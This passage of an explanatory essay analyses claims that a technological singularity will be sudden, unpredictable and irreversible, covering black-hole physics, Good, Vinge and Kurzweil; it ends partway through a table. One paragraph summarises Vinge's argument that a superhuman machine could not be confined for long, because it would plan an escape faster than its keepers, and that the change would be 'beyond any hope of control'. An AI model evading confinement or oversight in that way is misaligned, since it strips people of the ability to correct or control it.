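# The technological singularity and the event horizon: claims that technological change will be sudden, unpredictable and irreversible

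## What do "singularity" and "event horizon" mean, and what do they claim about technology?

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period when technological change breaks with all earlier history, usually because something more intelligent than humans has begun to drive it. The word has been used in roughly this way since the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann applied it to human affairs, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized it in the 1980s and 1990s. People later borrowed "event horizon", the physicists' term for the edge of a black hole, to mean a limit to foresight or a point of no return. Since 2025, heads of AI companies have used it for a line they say the world has already crossed.

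Most versions of the idea rely on superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It might be a machine or a human whose abilities have been enhanced by technology. The usual proposed route to machine superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the systems that produce its successors, and the successors then do the same. The statistician I. J. Good called the runaway version of this process an "intelligence explosion". Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, listed other proposed routes: self-replicating nanomachines, a merging of computing with biotechnology and nanotechnology, and an internet that might "suddenly awaken".

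Both terms have exact meanings in the sciences they come from, but writers on technology use them more broadly.

### Singularities in mathematics

A function has a singularity at a point where it has no value or stops behaving smoothly. Take 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is some fixed date. Ten years before T, the function equals 0.1. One year before, it equals 1, and about nine hours before, it equals 1,000. At T, the formula divides by zero and has no value. After T, it gives negative numbers, which are meaningless if the formula describes the size of a population or an economy. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth, which is growth by a fixed percentage each year, never becomes infinite.

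The term "essential singularity" comes from the theory of functions of complex numbers. At an ordinary infinite point, such as z = 0 for the function 1/z, the function grows without limit in magnitude from every direction. Near an essential singularity, the function tends to no limit, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/z) grows without limit as z approaches zero from the positive side and shrinks towards zero from the negative side. In any neighbourhood of zero, it takes every complex value except zero infinitely many times, so knowing that z is very close to zero is almost no help in predicting the function's value. Von Neumann used the phrase "essential singularity", but it is not known whether he meant it in this technical sense.

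Some singularities exist only in the description. Longitude is undefined at the North Pole, and a traveller who walks straight across the Pole jumps to the opposite longitude, though nothing unusual happens physically. A different coordinate system removes the jump. An infinity in a formula can likewise come from the formula rather than from what it describes.

### The black hole and its horizon

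A ball thrown upwards fast enough never falls back. At a distance r from the centre of a body of mass M, the speed it needs is √(2GM/r), where G is the constant that fixes the strength of gravity. Set that speed equal to the speed of light, c, and solve for the distance:

r = 2GM/c²

This is the Schwarzschild radius. It is about 3 kilometres for the Sun, whose actual radius is about 700,000 kilometres, and a little under a centimetre for the Earth. Any body that shrinks inside its own Schwarzschild radius becomes a black hole. The calculation above uses only Newton's physics, and John Michell had the basic idea in 1784. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains that a rocket that kept its engines firing could still escape from a Newtonian black hole. In Einstein's general relativity, where nothing can travel faster than light, the rocket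 could not escape.

In a black hole that does not rotate, the event horizon is the surface at the Schwarzschild radius, and the singularity lies at the centre. People outside physics often confuse the two, and the equations once encouraged the mistake because their original form gave infinities at both places. The infinity at the horizon comes from the choice of coordinates, much as longitude is undefined at the Pole. A change of coordinates removes it, but not the infinity at the centre. General relativity predicts that the history of anything that falls in ends at the centre after a finite time on its own clock. Many physicists take this prediction as a sign that the theory itself breaks down.

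Three properties of the event horizon have appealed to writers on technology. No signal from inside gets out. Nothing that goes in comes back, because inside the horizon moving towards the centre is as unavoidable as moving forward in time. And a traveller who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special as she crosses the horizon. A distant observer never sees her cross, because her signals arrive further and further apart and increasingly reddened, so she seems to freeze just above the horizon. To survive the crossing, she needs a black hole with the mass of about 10,000 Suns or more. Near a smaller one, gravity pulls so much harder on her feet than on her head that it tears her apart before she reaches the horizon.

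These results come from the theory without quantum effects. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes should radiate and slowly shrink, and *From mindless mathematics to thinking meat? (2017)* records that he later rejected the idea of event horizons at least twice. So even in physics, the claim that nothing ever comes back from inside an event horizon is still open to dispute.

The horizon's position also depends on the whole future. Writers on technology mention this property less often, but it may be the most instructive. Ashtekar and Krishnan work through a case of this kind in *Isolated and dynamical horizons and their applications*. Suppose that a collapsed star of ten solar masses has left a black hole about 30 kilometres in radius. If nothing more ever falls in, the event horizon sits at 30 kilometres. If another solar mass is going to fall in later, the horizon will end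 up at about 33 kilometres, and today's horizon already lies very slightly outside the 30-kilometre surface. A flash of light that leaves today from just beyond that surface will escape in the first case, but the extra mass will trap it in the second. Erik Curiel (2018), in *The Many Definitions of a Black Hole*, calls the horizon "prescient" for this reason and reports that many physicists find the feature troubling.

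So no local measurement can reveal an event horizon. *New theoretical approaches to black holes* (2008) points out that one can even form where there is no gravity to measure. Someone floating at the centre of a huge, collapsing shell of matter would feel no pull from the shell, and its light might not have reached her yet, but she could already be inside the horizon.

An event horizon guarantees no return, but nobody can locate one, so physicists who want a boundary they can measure turn to the apparent horizon, which is loosely a surface from which outgoing light, at a given moment, fails to spread. *Physical observability of horizons* (2014) shows that, in the spherical case, measurements over a finite region and a finite time can determine whether an apparent horizon is present. Curiel is more cautious, because someone would have to check the whole surface at once, which no single observer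 could do, and because the answer depends on how one divides spacetime into space and time. He adds that whatever enters an apparent horizon may later be able to leave.

### Four claims that the metaphors run together

People who say that a singularity is coming may be making any or all of four claims.

Acceleration is the claim that the rate of technological change is itself rising. Savings that earn compound interest also grow by more each year. At 5 per cent a year, 1,000 pounds earns 50 pounds in the first year, about 78 in the tenth and about 206 in the thirtieth. The growth is never sudden, the saver can work out every figure in advance, and she can take her money out.

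Discontinuity is the claim that change will depart abruptly from its earlier trend. Early on the morning of 3 September 1967, Sweden's traffic switched from the left side of the road to the right. The change was abrupt, but no acceleration led up to it, and the government had announced it years ahead. Such a change can also be reversed. Okinawa, where people had driven on the right since 1945, switched back to the left in 1978.

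Unpredictability means that people before the transition cannot forecast what follows it. The change need not be accelerating, start a new era or be permanent. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon two months from now, even if the weather there is following its usual patterns and any rain will be temporary.

Irreversibility is the claim that the transition cannot be undone. A change can be irreversible without being sudden or unpredictable. A mining company that takes the same tonnage from a coal seam every year depletes it gradually, and its engineers can calculate decades ahead when it will be empty, but they cannot restore the coal.

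The claims partly support each other. A sharp break makes any forecast that extends the old trend wrong, and rapid change leaves less time to correct a mistake. But a sharp break can be predictable, as the Swedish case shows, and change can accelerate without any of the other claims being true, as it does in the savings account. Good evidence that computers are improving ever faster therefore establishes only one of the four claims.

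### From the physics to the claims

Each feature of the mathematics and physics suggests something about technology, and each likeness gives out at some point.

| Feature | What it suggests about technology | Where the likeness gives out |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(T − t) climbs ever faster and has no value at T | Acceleration ending in discontinuity | A formula can fail while the thing it describes carries on |
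| Known laws fail at the central singularity | Discontinuity and unpredictability | A better theory may restore the laws |
| No signal comes out of the horizon | Unpredictability | The horizon blocks observation; it does not block calculation |
| Nothing comes back across the horizon | Irreversibility | The speed of light enforces this, and no known law does the same for technology |
| The traveller notices nothing on crossing | People could pass the point of no return unawares | Only a large black hole is so gentle |
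| The horizon's position depends on the future | Only hindsight could date the transition | Physicists have measurable substitutes |

Physicists cannot see inside a black hole, but they can calculate what happens to a traveller who crosses the event horizon, because general relativity still holds there. Their predictions fail only at the singularity, in the centre. So if the metaphor supports unpredictability at all, it does so through the singularity rather than the horizon. Brand quotes Hawking as saying that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". The horizon also blocks signals, but that adds little to the metaphor, since no signal from next year reaches anybody today anyway. Forecasters rely on regularities that they expect to last, so their ability to predict technological change depends on whether those regularities hold.

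The two metaphors also conflict, since "singularity" suggests a violent break and "event horizon" suggests a crossing that the people who make it cannot feel. Even the event horizon has opposite implications depending on the size of the black hole. Brand compared the strain of rapid change to a black hole stretching a traveller "like taffy", and feared that society might break apart as some people rushed ahead and others lagged behind. His comparison fits a small black hole, but a larger one would suggest a calm passage.

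If an analogy can support either conclusion, it is not evidence for one over the other. The properties of a black hole follow from equations that physicists have tested in other settings, and technology has no equivalent equations. A metaphor may still suggest a hypothesis worth examining. But someone who claims that technological change will be irreversible, for example, has to identify what would prevent people from going back, and the fact that light cannot leave a black hole does not help identify it.

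### Eden's three-part definition

Critics have often complained that "singularity" means something different in every book. Amnon Eden tried to answer them in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a self-funded report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He drew on *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays and rebuttals he published with three colleagues in 2013, and concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century include the ideas of superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

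The wording leaves open what accelerates, which may be intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output, or the pace of milestones in biological and cultural evolution. It also leaves open how long the discontinuity lasts, which may be a few hours or decades. Eden uses "superintelligence" to mean minds so far beyond ours that ordinary measures such as IQ lose their meaning. It could arise in machines or in enhanced humans, and he blames much of the confusion in public debate on people mixing up these two scenarios.

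His definition only partly matches the four claims. It includes superintelligence, which is a supposed cause of the change, whereas the four claims describe the change itself. It does not list unpredictability and irreversibility separately but includes them under discontinuity, which he explains with the event horizon, a boundary that outsiders cannot see past and also a point of no return. A reader who accepts that the change would be abrupt could easily accept, without noticing, that it would also be unpredictable and irreversible. The definition is also somewhat circular, because Eden decided which accounts were careful.

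Eden also says the metaphor comes from black holes, not mathematics, and Brand had likewise traced it to astrophysics. That may well be right for later writers, but it is a poor fit for von Neumann, whom Eden names as the source of the term. Von Neumann died in 1957, about ten years before "black hole" came into general use, and "essential singularity" is a mathematical term.

The best evidence that someone can accept one part of the definition and reject another is in Eden's report. Eden describes a counterargument by the physicist Eric Chaisson, which he calls powerful. Chaisson compares galaxies, living things, societies and machines by a single quantity, the rate of energy flow per unit of mass. He accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence as a next step in evolution, but he rejects discontinuity because, on a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier rises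 in complexity. Part of that disagreement is about timescale. A transition that takes thirty years would hardly show on a chart of the universe's 13.8 billion years, but it would fill most of a working life. Anyone who claims a discontinuity therefore needs to state which earlier trend the change is supposed to break and over what span of time.

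## What did Vinge and his predecessors claim?

The usual source for von Neumann's "essential singularity" is one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

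Later writers usually attribute this view to von Neumann. Ulam may well have meant it that way, but he does not quote von Neumann, date the conversation or say who made the point. Ulam told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a December 1957 letter that he had written the first draft in haste, though he still had time to change it.

The sentence describes acceleration and discontinuity. It does not address whether people could forecast what came next or go back. It also does not mention superhuman minds, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilization might come to value abstract science less, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The human affairs that could not continue may therefore have included science.

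The next page contains a hint of unpredictability. Ulam writes there that von Neumann used his detailed knowledge of history to forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical name for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. This method cannot extend a function to an essential singularity, so von Neumann may have meant a point where his own way of forecasting would fail, but Ulam does not make the connection. Ulam remembered most of von Neumann's forecasts about the approach and course of the Second World War as amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once.

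### Good's intelligence explosion

Good supplied a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
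4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument is nearly conclusive through the third step. One small gap is that the definition compares the machine with individuals, but teams design computers, and a machine could outperform every engineer on a team without outperforming the team as a whole.

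Good's argument for the fourth step is incomplete. A machine that can improve on its own design might not start a runaway, because the improvements might shrink. If the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving, the machines will improve forever but never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Whether the gains would shrink or grow is an empirical question, which researchers have since tried to answer with models of self-improvement.

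The explosion argument also assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists, so someone can accept the argument and still think that nobody will ever build one. Good thought that to build one, people would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he spent most of the paper on that problem. He proposed a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memories, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of brain cells work together as units.

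Good's condition about docility is strange, since people would have to learn from the machine how to control it. He did not claim that the machine would meet this condition. Yet he opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his judgement of how hard the problem was but does not weaken the argument about what such a machine would do.

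Good makes two of the four claims, acceleration and discontinuity, and attributes them to a cause absent from von Neumann's remark. He does not say that the world after the explosion would be unforeseeable or that people could never undo it, and his proviso implies that they might keep control.

### Vinge's first versions

Vinge combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism, apparently without having von Neumann in mind at first. In a 2001 interview with *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He had realized that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, the creative impetus would soon no longer come from people, and that what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He said he tried to look at precursors in his 1993 essay.

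Vinge first published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The singularity at the centre suits a claim about unpredictability better than the event horizon would have.

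The column's main claim is unpredictability, and Vinge took his example from his own field, science fiction. He thought the singularity already troubled writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In his view, a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. This fairly describes a difficulty novelists had, but it is weaker evidence about forecasting in general, because a novelist has to invent characters and daily life in detail, while a forecaster may need only the broad outline.

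The novel *Marooned in Realtime* followed in 1986, first as a serial in the magazine *Analog*. A handful of people from the twenty-first century wake from fifty million years of suspended animation and find the Earth empty of humans. They consider and reject alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war as explanations. The *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), a Liverpool University Press book about science fiction, quotes the remaining explanation. One character argues that almost every measure of progress grew exponentially for two thousand years. People who extrapolated the trends got results that seemed absurd but came true, such as vehicles faster than sound by the middle of the twentieth century and men on the Moon a little later. By 2200 people could raise human intelligence. Some decades later they could reach any goal that anyone could state without contradiction, and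 fifty years after that they were pursuing goals that nobody from an earlier age could understand. The character calls this a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

Vinge's character uses trends that held for two thousand years to work out when those same trends will fail. This is consistent, since an engineer can extrapolate the load on a bridge to find the day it will collapse, even though her load curve will be useless after that. But she knows the strength of the bridge from other tests, and Vinge's character has no such test of how much intelligence it takes to make progress incomprehensible.

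The novel's characters also have evidence that nobody has in real life. As Brand tells it, they find that innovations which used to take years were taking months and then days, and then the record stops. Vinge invented this evidence, but he meant the idea seriously. Brand reports that he predicted in an afterword that the Singularity would really happen, within his readers' lifetimes. A reviewer for the science-fiction magazine Reactor, who first read the book in 1987 and thought the Singularity was a terrific fictional idea, remembers being astonished by the afterword.

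### The argument of 1993

Vinge made his full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards (Vinge, 1993).

Vinge named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. People might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human. A large computer network and its users might wake up as a single superhuman mind. People might become so closely connected to computers that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge called the closer connection with computers intelligence amplification, and thought it much easier to achieve than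 pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Having several possible routes also made him more confident that superhuman intelligence would arise.

Having several routes makes success more likely only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of the four had a 30 per cent chance. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one route succeeded would be about 76 per cent. If all four needed the same thing, it could be as low as 30 per cent. By Vinge's own account, all four needed better computer hardware. He wrote that AI, networks and interfaces depended on it in large part, and in notes from 2003, which appear with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he added that the biological route did too, indirectly.

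Vinge therefore based his forecast largely on hardware, which had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range reasonable, and it has not yet ended.

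Getting a date from the hardware curve requires knowing how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed enormously. Vinge reports that at a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing a gap of a thousand would take about fifteen years, and closing a gap of ten billion about fifty.

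Vinge thought self-aware machines would need suitable software as well as powerful hardware. He expected developing that software to involve "lots of false starts", so the machines would probably arrive only when hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

Vinge reasoned that progress will be much faster when a greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that it will probably include the creation of still more intelligent beings on a still shorter timescale. His best support was an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran the trials even faster would create a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

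Vinge concluded that the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He could imagine it taking hours, as in Greg Bear's story "Blood Music". He called it a singularity because it would be a point where people must discard their models and "a new reality rules".

Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Without them, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge's account therefore leaves out Good's proviso about docility and the suggestion that people would stay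 in charge.

The 1993 paper makes all four claims, but the support for them is very uneven. Its only measurements are of computer hardware, and they show acceleration in computing, not in technology as a whole. Vinge simply describes that wider acceleration as the central feature of the century. Even his phrase for the break, an "exponential runaway", refers to growth that has no mathematical singularity.

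The claim of a discontinuity rests on the evolutionary analogy, which only partly supports it. Humans transformed the planet as no other animal had, and quickly by the standards of evolution, but it took them many thousands of years. Their rise is a precedent for a very deep change, but not for one that takes a month or an afternoon. When Vinge asked what would happen in the month or two after the singularity, he answered that he had "only analogies to point to", and gave the rise of humankind as one.

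The analogy has a different weakness as support for unpredictability, and Vinge himself exposed it. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He evidently thought that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not arrive at any human insight, even after living through a thousand years. But his evolutionary argument is about running trials faster, which is a difference of speed. It might explain why progress would accelerate. To show that people must discard all their models, he needed strong superhumanity, and he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like. He still described minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows, so he can hardly have thought the future a complete blank. He drew his argument for unpredictability from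 comparisons with animals, though that does not settle whether it succeeds.

Irreversibility is the least supported of the three claims. Vinge wrote that the human era would end and that the runaway would be "beyond any hope of control". He argued that nobody could confine a superhuman machine for long, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years to plan an escape while only minutes passed for them. He also argued that competition would make the singularity impossible to prevent. But a change that can't be prevented might still be reversible, and he gave no separate argument that this one would not be. He also wrote that people are free to choose the initial conditions, since even the largest avalanche begins with small things, though they may not know which nudge is the right one.

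### Who brought in "event horizon"?

In his 1993 paper, Vinge describes the difficulty science-fiction writers face as "an opaque wall across the future". He takes another image from physics, the shock that forms when a fast-moving gas passes a critical speed. The paper does not use the terms "event horizon" or "black hole".

The phrase "event horizon" appeared in Brand's introduction to the magazine version of Vinge's NASA paper. Brand, who had been haunted by the singularity since reading *Marooned in Realtime*, was guest editor of an issue of *Whole Earth Review* and asked Vinge for something on the subject. Vinge sent a revision of the paper, which appeared as *Technological Singularity* (1993). In the signed introduction, Brand wrote that accelerating technology was already distorting human institutions and expectations, whether or not people were approaching a metaphorical "event horizon"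 beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable. Vinge's text does not use the phrase. Someone may have used it before Brand, but he put it next to Vinge's name in print and used it again in a 1999 book to explain Vinge's idea.

By 1998 enthusiasts were using it. That year the economist Robin Hanson organized a debate on the singularity and published comments from thirteen people, with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list. One participant, Michael Lorrey, wrote there of the singularity's "event horizon" and thought that nobody would ever reach it. In a message that den Otter (1998) quoted in a reply, he argued that people's own intelligence would grow as they approached the horizon, so they could imagine more of what lay ahead. Lorrey's horizon therefore recedes as people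 approach it, more like the horizon at sea than a black hole's.

In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge said he preferred "singularity" to "horizon", partly because the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish. "Horizon" reminded him of earlier technological horizons, to which the flexible human mind had been able to adapt. But he agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. If so, its unpredictability depends on who is predicting it.

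Brand and Lorrey both used "event horizon" to mean a limit to what people can foresee or understand, and neither used it to argue that people could not turn back. Brand thought that even the idea of such a limit could do harm, because people who treat everything beyond an "imagined event horizon" as unknowable come to see haste as a virtue and praise reckless behaviour as decisive.

### Vinge's hedges

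Vinge sometimes made sweeping claims in interviews. A record of predictions at Elon University quotes him from *Wired* in 1995 as saying that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. He was much more modest in Hanson's debate three years later, where he started from two statements: that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but the debate frustrated him. In a message that Lorrey (1998) quoted, he complained that Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a little unfair, because Vinge had at least proposed a reason for the changes. But the modest version of his claim does not justify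 throwing out every model, since a less understandable future may still be partly predictable.

From the beginning, Vinge also considered what people would see if no singularity was coming. In 1993 he expected that, in that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

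Ten years later he thought he had missed the strongest objection. In his notes of 2003, Vinge wrote that people might have all the raw hardware they needed and still fail to organize it into anything superhuman. He put the worry into a half-joking law, by which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Under such a law, if E is effectiveness and H is hardware power,

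E = k log H

where k is a constant. If H doubles every two years, log H grows by the same fixed amount every two years, and so does E. Exponential progress in hardware would then yield only steady, linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge advised people to watch how large software projects fared, and whether engineers learned to apply the methods of biology to large networks of processors.

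In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), a set of conference notes, he added further signs that the causes of a singularity are missing. Large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), and software would be too poor to support radical hardware research. These signs are useful because people can check them, unlike the claim that an opaque wall hides the future. Their absence, however, would not show that a singularity was on the way.

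The same notes contain his most careful explanation of the word "singularity". He took from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, and noted that nothing has to become infinite there. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

By then Vinge had also weakened the claim that the change would be discontinuous. In a "hard takeoff" the transition might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. In a "soft takeoff" it would take years, and people might argue about when it had begun and ended. In 2003 he had allowed that a soft takeoff might take decades, or perhaps more than a century. A person could live through the middle of a transition that long without noticing a break. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff because it would leave time for planning and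 experiment, and he found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

Vinge concluded in 2005 that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. Someone could agree with this and still think the singularity unlikely, for example by giving catastrophe a 50 per cent chance, the singularity 30 per cent and a future of stagnant software 20 per cent. Earlier that year, in *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), he had presented the singularity as one scenario among several and called it "a little extreme". In 2007 he gave a talk on futures without a singularity. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), the one he thought most probable was a "Wheel of Time", a repeating cycle of catastrophe and recovery.

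## Does Kurzweil's exponential growth contain a break?

Vinge used the improvement of computer hardware mainly to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of text- and speech-recognition systems, made the improvement itself central to his argument. He holds that progress has followed one accelerating curve since life began, and that machines more intelligent than people will arrive as the curve continues to rise. He still writes of a rupture in history, so his version depends on whether a smoothly rising curve can contain one.

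### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that every evolutionary process speeds up because the methods it produces at one stage help to create the next stage. Engineers, for example, design new computers using existing ones. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applies the law to both.

Each technology follows an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as the method exhausts its potential. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end in this way by 2019. But he argued that engineers switch to a new technology whenever an old one nears its limit, so the successive S-curves join into one continuing exponential. His best evidence came from 49 calculators and computers spanning five technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors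 to integrated circuits. Across all five, the computing speed that $1,000 could buy kept rising. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000.

A series of S-curves does not always produce exponential growth. If each new technology multiplies performance by 1,000 over thirty years, performance grows exponentially. If the first multiplies it by 1,000, the next by 100 and the next by 10, the growth rate falls, even though every technology had a successor. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on each new technology improving performance by about the same factor as the last, and four changes of technology in one industry are weak evidence for a general law.

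He also proposed a small mathematical model. Let W be people's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = cW

where c is a constant, and the solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = cNW, and the percentage rate of growth itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth. The assumptions do most of the work. If each discovery were harder to make than the one before, the same computing power would add less knowledge, and growth would be slower.

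The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data has this double form. It puts the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y at

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

By this formula, computing power per dollar doubles in about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2025, 8 months in 2045 and 7 months in 2055. The doubling time shrinks by a little over 1 per cent every year, and 2045 is no different from the years on either side.

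Actual growth has been slower than the rise of about 220,000 times that the formula implies between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. The two sources may count calculations differently, but on Kurzweil's own figures, price-performance kept growing exponentially without the growth rate increasing.

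Kurzweil applied his law to technical progress as a whole, as well as to computing. He claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Continuous doubling would give about 15,000. The larger figure results if every year in a decade is given the rate reached at the end of that decade. A bigger difficulty is that progress, unlike computing speed, has no unit. Kurzweil measured its pace using lists of milestones, and someone had to decide which milestones to include.

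### The dates and the "rupture"

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, which means conversing in text so well that judges cannot tell them from people. In a set of questions and answers about the book, also titled *The Singularity Is Near*, he dated the Singularity to 2045. By then, he wrote, machines will be redesigning themselves in ever faster cycles, and unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow. He predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

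The threshold of a billion doesn't correspond to any feature of the curve. At one doubling a year, a threshold of a million would make the date about ten years earlier, and a threshold of a trillion would make it about ten years later. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asks in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* why the events Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would not already cause a profound and disruptive transformation.

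The 2024 book keeps both dates. Kurzweil now expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and to have extended their minds many millions of times by 2045. But his division of the history of the universe into six epochs makes the later date hard to interpret. The fifth epoch is the merger of human intelligence with technology. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity will begin with this epoch, and in 2024 he wrote that passing the Turing test, which he anticipates for 2029, will bring people into it. Together, these statements imply that the Singularity is a period that starts around 2029 and includes 2045.

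In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as change so rapid and profound that it "represents a rupture in the fabric of human history". A few paragraphs later he writes that, mathematically, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates remain finite. In the 2005 chapter he repeats the denial and softens the definition, saying that the changes will only "appear to rupture" history from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". People who merge with their machines would presumably keep up and see no break. Lorrey made much the same point in 1998 with his receding horizon.

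In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil also defines the Singularity as a future period of change so fast and deep that human life "will be irreversibly transformed". In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) writes "irreversibly altered" instead. Exponential growth is no evidence that the change would be irreversible. If anything in Kurzweil's account makes the change permanent, it is the merger of people with machines, and he would have to argue for that separately.

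Kurzweil uses the event horizon metaphor more cautiously than the word "rupture" would suggest. He writes that some would say people cannot look past the Singularity's event horizon and make complete sense of what lies beyond, but that he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to do so. In the questions and answers, he points out that people draw conclusions about the inside of black holes without having been there. He is right about the physics, but physicists have tested equations to reason with, whereas Kurzweil relies on a trend in computing and his own abstract reasoning. By 2024 he was more modest, and wrote that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts for particular decades.

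### Why an exponential has no knee

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technological trends were beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", after which growth quickly becomes explosive. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled some of the data in Kurzweil's book, correctly replies in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that exponential curves have no knees.

Suppose two charts show a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. One covers ten years and the other covers twenty, and each is just tall enough for its last value.

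| Year | Value | Height on the ten-year chart | Height on the twenty-year chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.002% |
| 7 | 128 | 12.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 16,384 | – | 1.6% |
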